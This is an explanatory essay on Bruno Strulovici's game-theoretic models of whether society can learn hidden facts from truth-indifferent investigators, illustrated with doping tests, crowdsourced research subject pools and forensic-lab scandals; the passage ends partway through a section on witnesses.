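# Can society learn facts from people who do not care about the truth? Evidence, incentives and honest reporting

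## What does it mean to learn a fact through someone who does not care about it?

In game theory, mediated learning means learning a fact only through the reports of people who have special access to it. In a criminal trial, for example, jurors who did not see the crime hear about it from a prosecutor. Suppose she wants convictions because they bring promotion, and she gains exactly as much from convicting an innocent defendant as from convicting a guilty one. Can the jurors learn anything from her? They cannot check her account against a known answer after the verdict. If doubts arise later, someone else has to investigate and report on the case, and that person also has career interests.

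In *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*, the economist Bruno Strulovici (2020) counts many facts outside the courtroom as facts of this kind: the net benefit of a vaccine, the validity of a theorem, the course of a historical event. The average citizen cannot check them, and there is no "public epiphany", a later moment when the truth comes out by itself. Weather forecasts are different because, although listeners depend on an expert, they can see the next day whether the forecast was right. Sport involves both kinds of fact. Spectators of a broadcast match can see whether the players keep to most of the rules, but they depend on laboratories to detect doping.

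Strulovici's answer to the jurors' question depends on whether the evidence runs out. He proved that if investigators work one after another, do not care about the truth and use up a limited stock of evidence as they go, the public learns nothing, whatever rewards and punishments it offers them. If the evidence lasts, the public can learn the truth by choosing the right rewards and punishments.

### Who counts as non-ethical

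In Strulovici's model investigators arrive in sequence. Each one either works, which means paying a cost c > 0 to look for evidence, or shirks, which costs nothing, and then sends a public message. Investigator i ends up with the payoff

U_i = V_i(m, ω) − c if she worked, and U_i = V_i(m, ω) if she shirked.

Here ω (omega) is the true state of the world, either "guilty" or "innocent", and m is the full list of messages, including those that other people send after the investigator. Her payoff, V_i, includes everything that happens to her as a result, such as pay, fines, fame and promotion. Strulovici calls her *non-ethical* if V_i does not depend on ω. If the truth switched from guilty to innocent while every report and every resulting decision stayed the same, a non-ethical investigator's payoff would not change.

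A prosecutor who seeks convictions fits the definition. Strulovici takes her payoff from William Landes's 1971 economic analysis of the courts. She gets a reward R if the court finds the defendant guilty and nothing otherwise, and the court bases its decision on the statements it has heard. But the definition classifies some people differently than the everyday sense of the word would.

| Reporter | She gains when | Non-ethical? |
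|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor who seeks convictions | the court convicts | Yes |
| Official on a flat salary | always, by the same amount | Yes |
| Journalist after a scoop | her story differs from earlier ones | Yes |
| Laboratory with a bonus for agreement | the next laboratory reports the same result | Yes |
| Conscientious prosecutor | the verdict matches the truth | No |
| Malicious prosecutor | the court convicts an innocent person | No |
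| Long-term investor in a drug | the drug works | No |

The malicious prosecutor is not ethical, as Strulovici himself remarks, but she does care whether the defendant is guilty, even though she wants the wrong outcome. Caring about the fact is necessary for being ethical but far from sufficient. The theory deals with people to whom the fact makes no difference, and such indifference is probably much more common than malice.

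Being biased toward one answer is different from being non-ethical. Unlike the conviction-seeker, the official on a flat salary has no favourite answer, but she is still non-ethical and has no reason to spend c on finding out the truth. A prosecutor who likes convictions but would be troubled by an innocent person going to prison is biased without being non-ethical, because the truth still affects her payoff.

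People who are paid for being right are the hardest to classify as caring or not caring about the truth. Whoever pays the prosecutor for accuracy does not see the true state ω either. *Mediated truth* (Strulovici, 2017), an earlier version of the theory, leaves ω out of the pay formula because the public can judge an investigator only by what other investigators report. Even an accidental discovery has to reach the public through someone whose motives are open to question. A bonus for accuracy is therefore a bonus for agreeing with other investigators' reports, and a laboratory that receives one remains non-ethical. It may care about the truth indirectly, if it expects the next laboratory to find the truth and report it. Any attempt to get honest reports through incentives alone depends on that expectation.

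The investor differs because her money depends on whether the drug works, whatever anybody says about it. Strulovici calls such stakes "skin in the game" and lists them among the ways to give people a direct interest in the facts. Greed, as well as conscience, can create this interest, so "non-ethical" is a slightly unfortunate term for people who lack it. But an investor who plans to sell her shares the week after the trial results come out cares about the report rather than whether the drug works, which puts her in the same position as the prosecutor.

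Simply raising the stakes does not help either. Strulovici observed in 2017 that an investigator is free to shirk when incentives are weak, but that strong incentives give her a reason to fabricate whichever result is rewarded. A police department under pressure to clear a notorious case may discount evidence that undermines its main lead. An expert witness on a company's payroll has reason to reach conclusions that suit the company. Fabrication is also often easier than honest investigation, since coercing a confession can take less effort than finding a real witness.

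### Where the question came from

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards whom husbands set over their wives. Leonid Hurwicz discussed the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), after sharing that year's economics prize for mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. He contrasted Juvenal's question with Plato's *Republic*, written about 500 years before Juvenal, in which Glaucon finds it absurd that a guardian should need a guard. Hurwicz saw that guards of guards would need guards of their own, and "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". He thought that voters, or guards who watch one another in a circle, could stop the regress.

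Hurwicz also objected that his fellow economists often treat an arrangement as self-enforcing once no player can gain by switching to another permitted move. This leaves out the moves that the rules forbid. Once people can cheat, someone has to enforce the rules, and an enforcer needs to know who cheated. Strulovici calls this habit a "heroic dichotomy" because the models assume that people are selfish within the rules but scrupulous about following them.

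Strulovici's first version of the problem was close to Juvenal's. In *Can rules and institutions be sustained by self-interested agents?* (2016), a four-page extended abstract, he imagined a large population in which investigators can shirk, fabricate evidence or take bribes, and are themselves investigated by others. Nobody in this population makes any effort, and the rules collapse. In the working paper of June 2017, he left out the bribes and the many temptations of daily life and considered a single fact investigated by one person after another. He attributed the failure there to "asymptotic scarcity", meaning that as evidence accumulates, the chance that any more exists falls toward zero. In the paper of March 2020, the central idea became "information attrition", the shrinking of the available evidence through use, decay, destruction or social barriers to further study. He also added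 witnesses, who obtain their evidence without effort.

The title of the 2020 paper refers to society as a whole. Strulovici reasons that courts and corruption inquiries depend on mediated learning, so if mediated learning needs ethical people, society needs them too. This is a large step from a theorem about one fact. The conclusion holds for rules whose enforcement depends on hidden facts, but Strulovici had acknowledged in 2016 that some breaches happen in plain view.

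No journal version of the 2020 paper has appeared. Strulovici's homepage and 2026 CV both list it as a working paper, and the CV does not mark it "revise and resubmit", as it does four other working papers. A short companion piece on bribery, *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, came out in the *AEA Papers and Proceedings* in 2021. The proofs of the main results are in the 2020 paper's appendix, and, as Strulovici points out, a proof remains available to read however many people have already checked it.

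Other fields that deal with unreliable speakers assume that at least some people are honest. The philosopher Paul Grice based his account of conversation on a "cooperative principle", under which speakers normally try to be truthful. In computer science, *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, allows for traitors who send conflicting messages but assumes that the loyal generals follow the agreed procedure. With oral messages, the problem can be solved only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. Strulovici asks what happens when everyone knows that no one cares about the truth.

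### What a report is worth

Suppose the jurors initially believe that the defendant is guilty with probability 30 per cent, which is their *prior*. A forensic test then supplies a *signal*, a piece of evidence that bears on the fact. Its accuracy, which Strulovici writes as π, is 80 per cent, meaning that it gives the correct result for 80 per cent of guilty defendants and 80 per cent of innocent ones. Out of 1,000 defendants like this one, 240 of the 300 who are guilty and 140 of the 700 who are innocent would test "guilty". So 240 of the 380 "guilty" results are correct, and a juror who sees such a result should raise the probability of guilt to 63 per cent, which is the *posterior*.

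The arithmetic is simpler with odds. Each "guilty" signal multiplies the odds of guilt by π/(1 − π), which is 4 here, and each "innocent" signal divides them by 4. The odds start at 3 to 7. One "guilty" result raises them to 12 to 7, and a second raises them to 48 to 7, a probability of 87 per cent. If the second result were "innocent" instead, the probability would return to 30 per cent.

This multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent given the truth, meaning that an error in one test does not make an error in the next more likely. German, French and Austrian police once found the same woman's DNA at 40 crime scenes over fifteen years and took her for a serial killer, the "Phantom of Heilbronn". The DNA came from a worker at the factory that made their cotton swabs. Because the 40 matches shared this source of error, together they were hardly stronger evidence than a single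 match.

The jurors do not see the test. They hear only what the prosecutor says about it, and how much they can learn from her depends on how she decides what to say. Suppose they believe that she runs the test half the time and reports it faithfully, and otherwise just says "guilty". She will then say "guilty" about 90 per cent of guilty defendants and 60 per cent of innocent ones. Hearing "guilty" therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.5, which raises the jurors' probability of guilt from 30 per cent to 39 per cent. If she says "innocent", they can believe her as fully as the test itself, because she never says it without having run the test, and their probability falls to 10 per cent. If they instead believe that she says "guilty" every time, the factor is 1 and they stay at 30 per cent.

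Game theorists use the idea of *equilibrium* to identify which of these patterns can last. Hurwicz describes it as a situation in which no player gains by changing only his or her own strategy. Strulovici uses a version called perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which also requires that people draw their beliefs from one another's strategies by the arithmetic above, and that each person acts as well as possible, given those beliefs, at every turn.

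Suppose the jurors convict if they think the defendant is at least 60 per cent likely to be guilty, and they trust the prosecutor to run the test and report the result. When she says "guilty", their estimate rises to 63 per cent and they convict. She would then do better to skip the test, save its cost and say "guilty" every time, so the jurors' trust cannot last. She can, however, go on saying "guilty" every time while the jurors ignore her, because her report gives them no information and running the test would not change their verdict. Strulovici calls this kind of equilibrium uninformative; an informative one needs at least one investigator who does the work with positive probability.

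The same arithmetic applies to political disputes. Suppose two citizens put the probability of guilt at 30 and 70 per cent, and both take the prosecutor for a conviction-seeker. Their estimates will not change, whereas three honest tests pointing to guilt would have raised them to 96 and 99 per cent. Strulovici considers this one reason sensible people can stay divided over a corruption charge after all the official reports are in.

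The prosecutor loses nothing just by making a false claim, so something has to penalise a false "guilty" more than a true one. Suppose an honest second examiner runs an independent test of the same accuracy after the verdict, and the prosecutor pays a fine if she said "guilty" and the new result is "innocent". If her own test pointed to innocence, a claim of guilt carries a 74 per cent risk of the fine. If it pointed to guilt, the risk is 42 per cent. If the fine is 1.7 times her reward for a conviction, she does best to say "guilty" only when her own test points to guilt, even though she does not care whether the defendant is guilty. She will also run the test, as long as it costs less than about a tenth of that reward.

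This works only if the second examiner is ethical. If another non-ethical official takes her place and says whatever suits her, the prosecutor's risk of being contradicted no longer depends on what the test found, so the fine falls on liars and truth-tellers alike. The fine would work again only if the second official had a reason to be honest, which would require a third report based on evidence that the first two have not used up.

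## Why does honest reporting collapse when checking uses up the evidence?

Sport already has a second examiner of the kind that would make the prosecutor's fine work. Doping officials divide an athlete's blood or urine into an "A" sample and a "B" sample, and if the A sample tests positive, a laboratory tests the B sample as well. Strulovici uses this routine to show how a second opinion can be worth nothing. His example rests on five premises:

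1. There are two samples, and testing a sample destroys it.
2. Laboratory A goes first and publicly announces a result for sample A. Laboratory B hears this and then announces a result for sample B.
3. A test costs money, and outsiders cannot see whether a laboratory really ran one.
4. Neither laboratory cares whether the athlete doped, and everyone knows this.
5. No other evidence will ever settle the matter.

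The example favours the system by using two separate laboratories, since in practice one laboratory often stores and tests both samples. Even so, neither laboratory runs a test, and the public learns nothing from either announcement. The explanation starts with Laboratory B.

### Why nobody tests the last sample

By the time Laboratory B has to act, sample A is gone and B holds the only evidence left, so nobody can contradict it. If B gains from a positive result, perhaps because catching a famous athlete brings publicity, it will announce a positive whatever the blood contains and has no reason to run a test. If it gains from a negative result, perhaps because the sport's governing body is putting pressure on it, it will announce a negative and also save the cost of the test.

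A laboratory that is indifferent between the two announcements has no reason to lie, but it also has no reason to pay to find out the truth. If the test were free, the laboratory might as well run it and report the result, but a cost of even one cent would be enough to stop it.

Laboratory B's preference may depend on what Laboratory A announced. For instance, if B earns a bonus for agreeing with A, it wants to repeat A's result whether or not the athlete doped, so it still has no use for a test.

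Laboratory A can predict this. It may care a great deal about being contradicted, but B's announcement will depend at most on what A announced, not on the blood. The consequences of each announcement are therefore the same for A whether its own sample is doped or clean. So A, like B, skips the test and announces whichever result benefits it more. This is called incentive unravelling, because when the last reporter has no reason to be honest, the one before it loses its reason too.

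Larger rewards and fines do not help. The prosecutor's fine worked because an honest second examiner was more likely to contradict a false claim than a well-founded one. Laboratory B is equally likely to contradict either, so even a fine a thousand times as large gives A no reason to tell the truth. Paying B more also fails, because whoever pays B sees only announcements.

A majority vote does not help either. Suppose there is a third sample and a Laboratory C, and the athlete is found guilty if two of the three laboratories announce a positive. If A and B agree, C's vote cannot change the verdict. If they disagree, C decides the case alone, with nobody left to contradict it. Either way, what is in C's sample does not affect which vote is better for C, so C does not test. B then knows that C's vote will carry no information, so B is in the same position as when there were only two laboratories.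 Strulovici notes that the result is the same for any number of laboratories and any voting rule, provided that they announce their results one after another. It does not cover simultaneous testing, in which no laboratory goes last.

The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. If everyone trusted Laboratory B to be honest, its announcement would again depend on the blood, and A would risk being contradicted if it lied.

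### A thousand samples in the freezer

A bigger stock of samples would not solve the problem. Suppose that the athlete left 1,000 samples instead of two, and that the supply of laboratories is endless. There would still be a last sample, even though there would be no last laboratory.

A laboratory will pay for a test only if it sees some chance that a later laboratory will test another sample. If none does, all later announcements will be the same whatever is in the blood, and the laboratory gains nothing by reporting honestly. The later laboratory needs the same chance that someone will test after it, and so on. But each test uses up a sample. If there are 1,000 samples, nobody has a reason to test the last one, because no test can follow it. Hence nobody has a reason to test the 999th, and the argument runs back to the first. The same argument applies to any finite number of samples.

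Laboratories cannot see one another's work, so a laboratory might hope that some of its predecessors only pretended to test, leaving more samples than the announcements suggest. Strulovici shows that such hopes cannot keep everyone honest. If learning continued, it would with some probability reach a point where almost certainly no more than one sample was left and a laboratory was still supposed to report informatively. That is Laboratory B's situation, in which informative reporting is impossible for the reasons already given. High rewards only delay the problem. They let a smaller chance of a later check keep a laboratory honest, but as the samples run out, that chance falls below the level that any fixed reward requires.

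All 1,000 samples therefore stay in the freezer, because the laboratories refuse to start testing when they know that the evidence would eventually run out. Strulovici calls this virtual attrition. An inspector who opened the freezer would find plenty of evidence and would probably blame the lack of testing on laziness or a small budget. In real attrition, the samples are actually used up. This could happen if everyone wrongly believed that the last laboratory was honest, since the earlier ones could then have good reason to test. Learning would break down only once the samples were gone.

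The reasoning is hard to fault with two laboratories but much harder to apply with a thousand. The first laboratory has to think through a very long chain of other people's decisions. It also has to be sure that everyone along the chain is indifferent to the truth and is sure of the same about everyone else. The proof holds because its premises include all this, but it is a much less reliable prediction of what would happen with a real freezer containing 1,000 samples.

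### How this differs from herding

Economists already had a well-known explanation of how people who learn from one another in sequence can get stuck. Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published herding models in 1992. In these models, each person has some private information, sees what earlier people chose, and wants to choose correctly.

Suppose two restaurants are equally likely to be the better one, and each diner has a tip that is correct 80 per cent of the time. The first two diners follow their tips to the restaurant on the left, which makes the odds 16 to 1 in its favour. A third diner whose tip favours the restaurant on the right divides these odds by 4, still gets 4 to 1 for the left, and goes left. Everyone after her reasons in the same way, so their choices reveal nothing about their tips.

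Learning stops among the diners too, but only after two honest pieces of information have come out, and the crowd ends up in the better restaurant 94 per cent of the time. In the doping example, as Strulovici points out, learning fails from the first laboratory onward and the public never changes its initial belief. Someone could restart learning among the diners by asking the third one what her tip was, but asking the laboratories would not help because they never looked at the evidence.

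### Four ways for evidence to run out

A blood sample is a disposable signal because only one investigator can use it. Strulovici also gives an example from particle physics, where observing a phenomenon changes it. Use is one of four sources of attrition he lists. Evidence also decays, as when a laboratory stores samples badly or witnesses die.

People also destroy evidence on purpose. In 1973 Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, ordered the destruction of all documents on MK-Ultra, the agency's mind-control experiments. In 2005 the agency's head of operations ordered the destruction of videotapes of harsh interrogations of two detainees.

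The fourth source is social. Once some researchers claim that a drug harms people, giving it to anyone else to check may become politically impossible. A researcher's report therefore affects how much evidence her successors will have. Reporting harm makes it less likely that anyone will ever contradict her, while reporting that the drug is safe invites more trials.

Several of these sources can affect the same fact. A fire in the German parliament building in February 1933 helped the Nazis to take full power, and historians still disagree about who set it. The authorities beheaded the man convicted of the arson, Marinus van der Lubbe, in 1934. All but one of the men from the SA, the Nazi paramilitary force, who allegedly took part were murdered in a purge that year, and the forensic traces are gone. Fritz Tobias, the leading proponent of the view that van der Lubbe acted alone, kept in his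 files a 1955 affidavit that contradicted him. In it, a former SA man stated that he and others had driven van der Lubbe to the building when it was already burning. The affidavit became public only in 2019. Strulovici rightly treats the case as an example of attrition, but the affidavit also shows that hidden evidence can resurface, so a historian who lies about the fire runs a small risk of being contradicted by a document that turns up later.

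### Do experimenters run out of people?

Strulovici argues that psychologists face a version of the doping problem because taking part in an experiment changes people. Someone who has taken part once is no longer a good subject for the same experiment, so each study leaves fewer people to check its results with. His example is the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which volunteers played guards and prisoners. Philip Zimbardo, who ran it, later described telling the guards to make the prisoners feel powerless, an instruction that greatly reduces the experiment's scientific value. It came to light through his own 2007 book, not through a repetition of the experiment.

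Researchers can measure how scarce subjects are. For about a decade, many social scientists recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people did short tasks for small payments. Amazon advertised 500,000 workers, but *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers* (Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues, 2015) estimates that an average laboratory could reach only about 7,300 in any three months. The estimate relies on a method that ecologists use to count fish. If you catch and mark 100 fish, and a tenth of your next catch carries the mark, the lake holds about 1,000. The researchers treated the participants of seven laboratories between 2012 and 2015 as the catch. Half of the workers a laboratory could reach left within about seven months, and about 1,900 new ones arrived each quarter. At 1,000 participants per study, seven studies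 with no overlap would nearly exhaust the pool, and the newcomers would be enough for fewer than two more studies per quarter.

Later estimates are much higher. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2018), in *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers*, posted a 30-second survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and put the population at more than 100,000, although only about 2,000 were active at any moment. They object that the figure of 7,300 assumes that all workers are equally likely to take part. If some take part much more often than others, the same people keep reappearing in the samples, and the population looks smaller than it is. Stewart and colleagues had checked for this by leaving out their most frequent participants, which raised the combined estimate for all seven laboratories only from 11,800 to 12,400. Part of the disagreement is about what to count, since one laboratory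 can reach only some of the site's workers in three months.

Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019), in *Tapped out or barely tapped?*, counted workers directly rather than estimating. They found 250,810 different workers in the records of a company that helped researchers run studies on the site. More than half of the American workers active in any year were new, with about 4,700 arriving each month. The pool seemed small because researchers kept drawing on the same people. The busiest 5.7 per cent of workers did 42 per cent of the tasks. Many studies admitted only workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which shut out the least experienced workers, about a third of the total.

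These numbers are a problem for the human-subjects example, because the argument about 1,000 samples requires a limit on how much evidence will ever exist. If 4,700 new people arrive every month for ever, there is no last participant, and the unravelling cannot start. (The outcome then depends on how likely it is, at each stage, that more evidence remains, which is the subject of the general theorem.) An experiment also uses up a person less completely than a test uses up a blood sample. Stewart and colleagues cite evidence that effects shrink when people meet an experiment for the second time, but Robinson and colleagues found few studies in which earlier exposure changed how Mechanical Turk workers behaved. And the seven laboratories did use their participants, in 689 batches of sessions, whereas in a case of pure virtual attrition they would have left them alone. Perhaps the researchers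 cared about the truth, or expected others to repeat their work, or never thought of the pool as finite; the counts are consistent with each explanation.

The inflow of new subjects can stop, however. Amazon announced that it would close Mechanical Turk permanently on September 30, 2026, and Lee (2026), in *Changes to key digital platforms may impact Nebraska research projects*, advised the university's researchers to revise their plans. Researchers can still look for the same workers elsewhere. Strict limits are more plausible when the question concerns a fixed group of people, such as the survivors of one disaster. General psychology has a large, constantly renewed supply of people, and a shortage of money or interest is probably a greater obstacle to checking than a shortage of subjects.

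### Moscow and Massachusetts

Two laboratory scandals illustrate parts of the argument but do not test it. Somebody exposed both scandals, whereas nobody would ever expose the laboratories in the doping example. Ordinary corruption and bad management could also explain them both without game theory.

In December 2014, after the German broadcaster ARD had accused Moscow's anti-doping laboratory of hiding positive tests, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) ordered the laboratory to keep all its A and B samples frozen. The director, Grigory Rodchenkov, replied the next day that "the whole collection" was safe. According to WADA's *The Independent Commission Report #1* (2015), auditors arrived a week later and learned that the laboratory held only 3,000 samples, despite having room for 8,000 to 10,000. Rodchenkov told them he had done some cleaning up, and they established that he had ordered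 the disposal of 1,417 samples on the Saturday before their visit. In two interviews in 2015, he admitted that he had done it to limit the audit and to keep another laboratory from finding anything incriminating, and a member of his staff confirmed this. The Russian Investigative Committee also accuses him of destroying the samples.

Rodchenkov evidently thought that a second test would be a real threat, so he removed the evidence. Evidence can also run short through ordinary use, as it did in an earlier case. In 2012 the agency had 67 samples moved from Moscow to a laboratory in Lausanne, which found signs of six steroids in a sample that Moscow had reported as negative. The Lausanne laboratory could not confirm the finding to the required standard, partly because too little of the sample was left.

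The Moscow laboratory did a good deal of testing, which is an important departure from the model. McLaren (2016), in *The independent person report*, found that it worked within a state-dictated system for protecting doped athletes, the "Disappearing Positive Methodology". Staff also told WADA's commission that they analysed a few unlabelled samples each month and destroyed the records. The commission concluded that they did this to find out how long drugs stayed in the body and to keep athletes below the limits. If so, whoever sent those samples wanted accurate results, because an athlete who was not clean in time might fail a test elsewhere, so the laboratory had reason to give them accurate results even as it had reason to give everyone else inaccurate ones.

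In Massachusetts the failure was closer to plain shirking. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the state's Hinton drug laboratory, analysed substances that the police had seized. In August 2012 she admitted to "dry-labbing", or reporting results without running all the required tests, and to tampering with samples to turn negative results into positive ones. No second test had caught her. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) traces her exposure to two colleagues, who asked to speak privately with a State Police official within days of the police taking over the laboratory. They told him that the previous managers had been so impressed by her productivity that they ignored the warning signs. If that is right, her standing depended on how many results she delivered, not on whether they were correct,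 and skipping tests let her deliver more.

The inspector general found no evidence that any other chemist at the laboratory had falsified results. That finding is better supported for tampering than for dry-labbing. In an affidavit published by the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts, Segal (2016) pointed out that the inquiry had concentrated on tampering and that its report uses the term "dry labbing" only once.

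Unlike a doping sample, a bag of seized powder usually survives its test. Someone could have repeated Dookhan's analyses while she worked at the laboratory, but its quality controls dealt mainly with whether the equipment worked. So a lack of evidence to retest cannot explain why she got away with her misconduct for years, though it did limit the later investigation. The inspector general began to retest about 2,000 samples for which the laboratory had withheld inconsistent results. Police had already destroyed others under court orders after the cases ended, and he could only recommend treating those cases with more concern. According to a later report by the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General, the state's highest court dismissed more than 21,000 drug convictions in 2017 because of Dookhan's misconduct.

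## What if nobody knows how much evidence is left?

The doping laboratories know that there were two samples to start with. In an example from Strulovici, by contrast, a criminal has left ten pieces of forensic evidence at a crime scene, but the detective does not know how many there are. If she takes over the case from a colleague, she also does not know how hard he looked or whether he made up what he reported.

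Not knowing how much evidence is left may help keep investigators honest. Laboratory B could lie safely because it knew that it held the last sample, but a detective who can never be sure that she has found the last clue always runs some risk that a successor will contradict her. Whether that risk is large enough to keep her honest depends on what everyone believes about the remaining evidence, and new findings can change those beliefs in either direction. Finding a bloodstain leaves one fewer to find, but it may also be a sign that there is much more evidence. If the bloodstain contradicts earlier reports, it suggests that earlier investigators lied, so evidence that they claimed to have used up may still be there.

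### The model

In Strulovici's general model, the evidence is a list of signals. The length of the list is random and may be infinite, and all investigators begin with the same beliefs about it. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A new investigator arrives. She has heard every earlier report, but she does not know who worked or what they found.
2. She works, at a cost c > 0, or shirks. Nobody else can see which.
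3. If she works and at least one signal remains, she finds one with probability λ (lambda), which is greater than 0 and at most 1. That signal leaves the list, so nobody can find it again. If no signals remain, she finds nothing.
4. She sends a public message, which may have nothing to do with what she found.

Another investigator always follows. Each one's payoff is V_i(m), minus c if she worked, as before. V_i(m) can take any form as long as it lies between −P, the harshest punishment, and R, the highest reward. It may reflect how careers work in her profession, or a planner may have designed it to encourage honesty. Strulovici assumes that the planner keeps every promise, so a failure can't be due to unpaid rewards.

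Other assumptions in the model also help the planner. Evidence does not decay and nobody destroys it, though decay or destruction would make failure more likely. The signals can be related to one another in any way, and the main result still holds if evidence is easier to find when there is more of it. The limits on payoffs do constrain the planner, since she cannot keep offering each investigator more than the last for ever, but no real institution could do that either.

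### How likely does more evidence have to be?

Let F^k be the probability, before anyone starts, that there are at least k signals (the k is a label, not a power). If the roll of a die determines the number of signals, F^1 is 1, F^4 is a half and F^7 is zero. Strulovici's Theorem 1 then runs:

For any fixed R, P, c and λ, there are positive thresholds T_1, T_2, T_3, … such that every equilibrium is uninformative if F^k < T_k for at least one k.

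Investigators therefore have to think it likely enough that there is at least one signal, likely enough that there are at least two, and so on without end. If the probability is too low at any number, nobody ever works and the public learns nothing. One such equilibrium is easy to find, because people who expect all later reports to be empty have no reason to work. It was harder to rule out every other equilibrium under every possible scheme of rewards and punishments.

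Under this theorem, learning fails if there is any upper limit on the supply of signals. If nobody thinks that there can be more than 1,000 signals, F^1001 is zero, which is below T_1001 whatever that threshold is. A planner who raises R may lower the thresholds, but she cannot bring them down to zero, so learning fails at every level of reward. This is true even if the exact number of signals is uncertain, such as when it depends on the roll of a die.

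If the amount of evidence has no upper limit, whether society can learn depends on how fast F^k falls as k rises. Suppose an archive holds at least one relevant document, and each document has an even chance of leading to another. The archive then holds only two documents on average, but F^k halves at each step. Strulovici's Theorem 2 shows that suitable rewards can make learning possible when F^k falls at a constant rate like this. Learning can therefore be possible with an average of two documents but impossible with exactly 1,000 blood samples, because the thousandth sample is certainly the last, while there is an even chance of another document however many historians have already found.

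The same contrast shows a weakness in Theorem 1 as a prediction. Suppose the archive cannot hold more than a million documents. The chance of reaching that limit is so small that no historian could tell this archive from an unlimited one. Yet learning is possible in the unlimited archive and impossible in the limited one, where the failure would spread back from the millionth document. If historians ignored such a remote possibility, they could behave the same way in both archives, and hardly any of them would be worse off. An upper limit is a serious threat when investigators may come near it, but the theorem is a poor guide to what real people would do when they almost certainly will not.

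### The minimum chance of finding anything

T_1 is the only threshold with a simple formula. To derive it, Strulovici adds the same amount to all of an investigator's payoffs so that the worst becomes zero, which does not affect her choices. From here on, R is the difference between the best and worst payoffs. If the harshest fine is 40c and the highest reward is 60c, where c is the cost of working, then R is 100c.

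Let F be the probability that at least one signal remains when an investigator arrives. She can compare working with shirking and then sending whatever message she would have sent after a fruitless search.

- If no signals remain, both plans lead to the same message. Her successors will find nothing either way, so their reports will not depend on which plan she chose. Working gains her nothing and costs her c.
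- If at least one signal remains, working may bring her a better payoff, but the improvement cannot exceed R.

Her expected gain from working is therefore at most F × R, and she will work only if this covers the cost:

F × R ≥ c, which means F ≥ c/R.

When the range R is 100c, nobody works unless the chance that evidence remains is at least 1 per cent. If the planner widens the range tenfold, the minimum falls to 0.1 per cent. Both figures assume that the investigator receives the largest possible gain whenever evidence exists, so the true minimum can be higher. If she would overlook existing evidence half the time, for example, the 1 per cent minimum doubles to 2 per cent, because a failed search leaves her no better off than the lazier plan.

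### From one signal to the next

A small example shows why this minimum discourages investigators from working long before the evidence is gone. Suppose there are either one or two signals, with equal probability, and anyone who looks for a remaining signal finds it. If the first two investigators both work for certain, the third knows that nothing is left and shirks. The second then has no reason to work, so the first has no reason to work either.

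Investigators might try to leave later ones a chance of finding a signal by working only some of the time. If the first investigator works with probability one half, the second puts the chance that a signal remains at 75 per cent, and the third can also hope to find one. But any further work lowers the chance for the next investigator, and once it falls below c/R, all work stops. An investigator who works when the chance is close to that minimum can expect almost nobody to check her.

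Strulovici's proof turns this idea into an induction, in which each step builds on the last. He first shows that investigators need a minimum chance that at least one signal remains, then uses this to show that they need a minimum chance that at least two remain, then three, and so on. The step from one to two is a proof by contradiction, which starts by assuming that someone would still work however close to zero the chance of two or more remaining signals came.

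1. The chance of two or more signals will probably stay tiny. New information cannot be expected to raise a belief on average, so a chance that now stands at one in a million has at most a one in 1,000 risk of ever climbing to one in 1,000. From now on, almost everyone will think that there is one signal or none.
2. Discoveries lower beliefs about what remains. Whoever finds the only signal leaves nothing behind. Her successors cannot see whether she found it, but they know how likely she was to do so, and on average they lower their estimate to match.
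3. Beliefs can fall only so far. Nobody works once the chance of a remaining signal is below c/R. Each investigator who does work needs some prospect that another will work after her, so her report must often leave the estimate high enough for work to continue.
4. Little later work can be expected. Consider a case in which someone works although the chance of a remaining signal is about as low as it can be without stopping all work. Later work would push the chance lower, and there is hardly any room for that, so there can be hardly any later work.
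5. The present investigator's pay barely depends on the truth. If almost certainly nobody works after her, later reports will be nearly the same whatever she found. She would gain less than c by working, so she shirks, which contradicts the assumption that she works.

There must therefore also be a minimum chance that at least two signals remain. By the same reasoning, if there must be a minimum chance that at least k signals remain, there must also be a minimum chance that at least k + 1 remain.

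Iceberg discoveries, which suggest that more evidence remains than before, seem to break the second step, but Strulovici shows that they must be rare. Suppose the chance that at least one signal remains is 2 per cent and the chance that two or more remain is one in a million. After an iceberg discovery, the chance that another signal remains would be more than 2 per cent. If a search had probability q of producing such a discovery, the chance of two or more signals would therefore be at least 2 per cent of q. Since that chance is only one in a million, q cannot exceed one in 20,000.

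A fruitless search is informative too, and an investigator might work so that she can credibly announce that no evidence is left. This can motivate her only if there is a real chance that none is left. In that case, her announcement lowers the public's estimate of how much remains, much as a discovery does, and the two together can lower that estimate only so far.

The proof shows that the thresholds exist, but nobody could use it to assess a real institution. Because it works by contradiction, it gives no value for T_2 or any later threshold, and its constants are enormous. One of them, which Strulovici calls G, equals (128 × R³/c³)² when λ is 1. With R at 100c, that is about 16 million billion. So in the step from one signal to two, he derives the contradiction from cases where the chance of two or more signals is below about 2 in 10^33, and nobody can estimate such a probability for a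 crime scene. The true thresholds may be much higher, and learning would then fail far more often than these constants suggest. If the supply has a known upper limit, the thresholds' exact values don't matter, because a probability of zero is below any positive threshold. If the supply has no limit, learning may fail, but Theorem 1 gives no practical way to find out whether it will.

### Witnesses who get their evidence free

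So far every investigator has had to pay for evidence, but witnesses get it without trying, as when a neighbour hears a shot or a nurse sees a doctor alter a chart. A laboratory that is indifferent to the truth would refuse to run a test that cost even one cent. An indifferent witness already has her evidence, so she loses nothing by telling the truth. If everyone expects her to tell it, her report can help keep earlier investigators honest.

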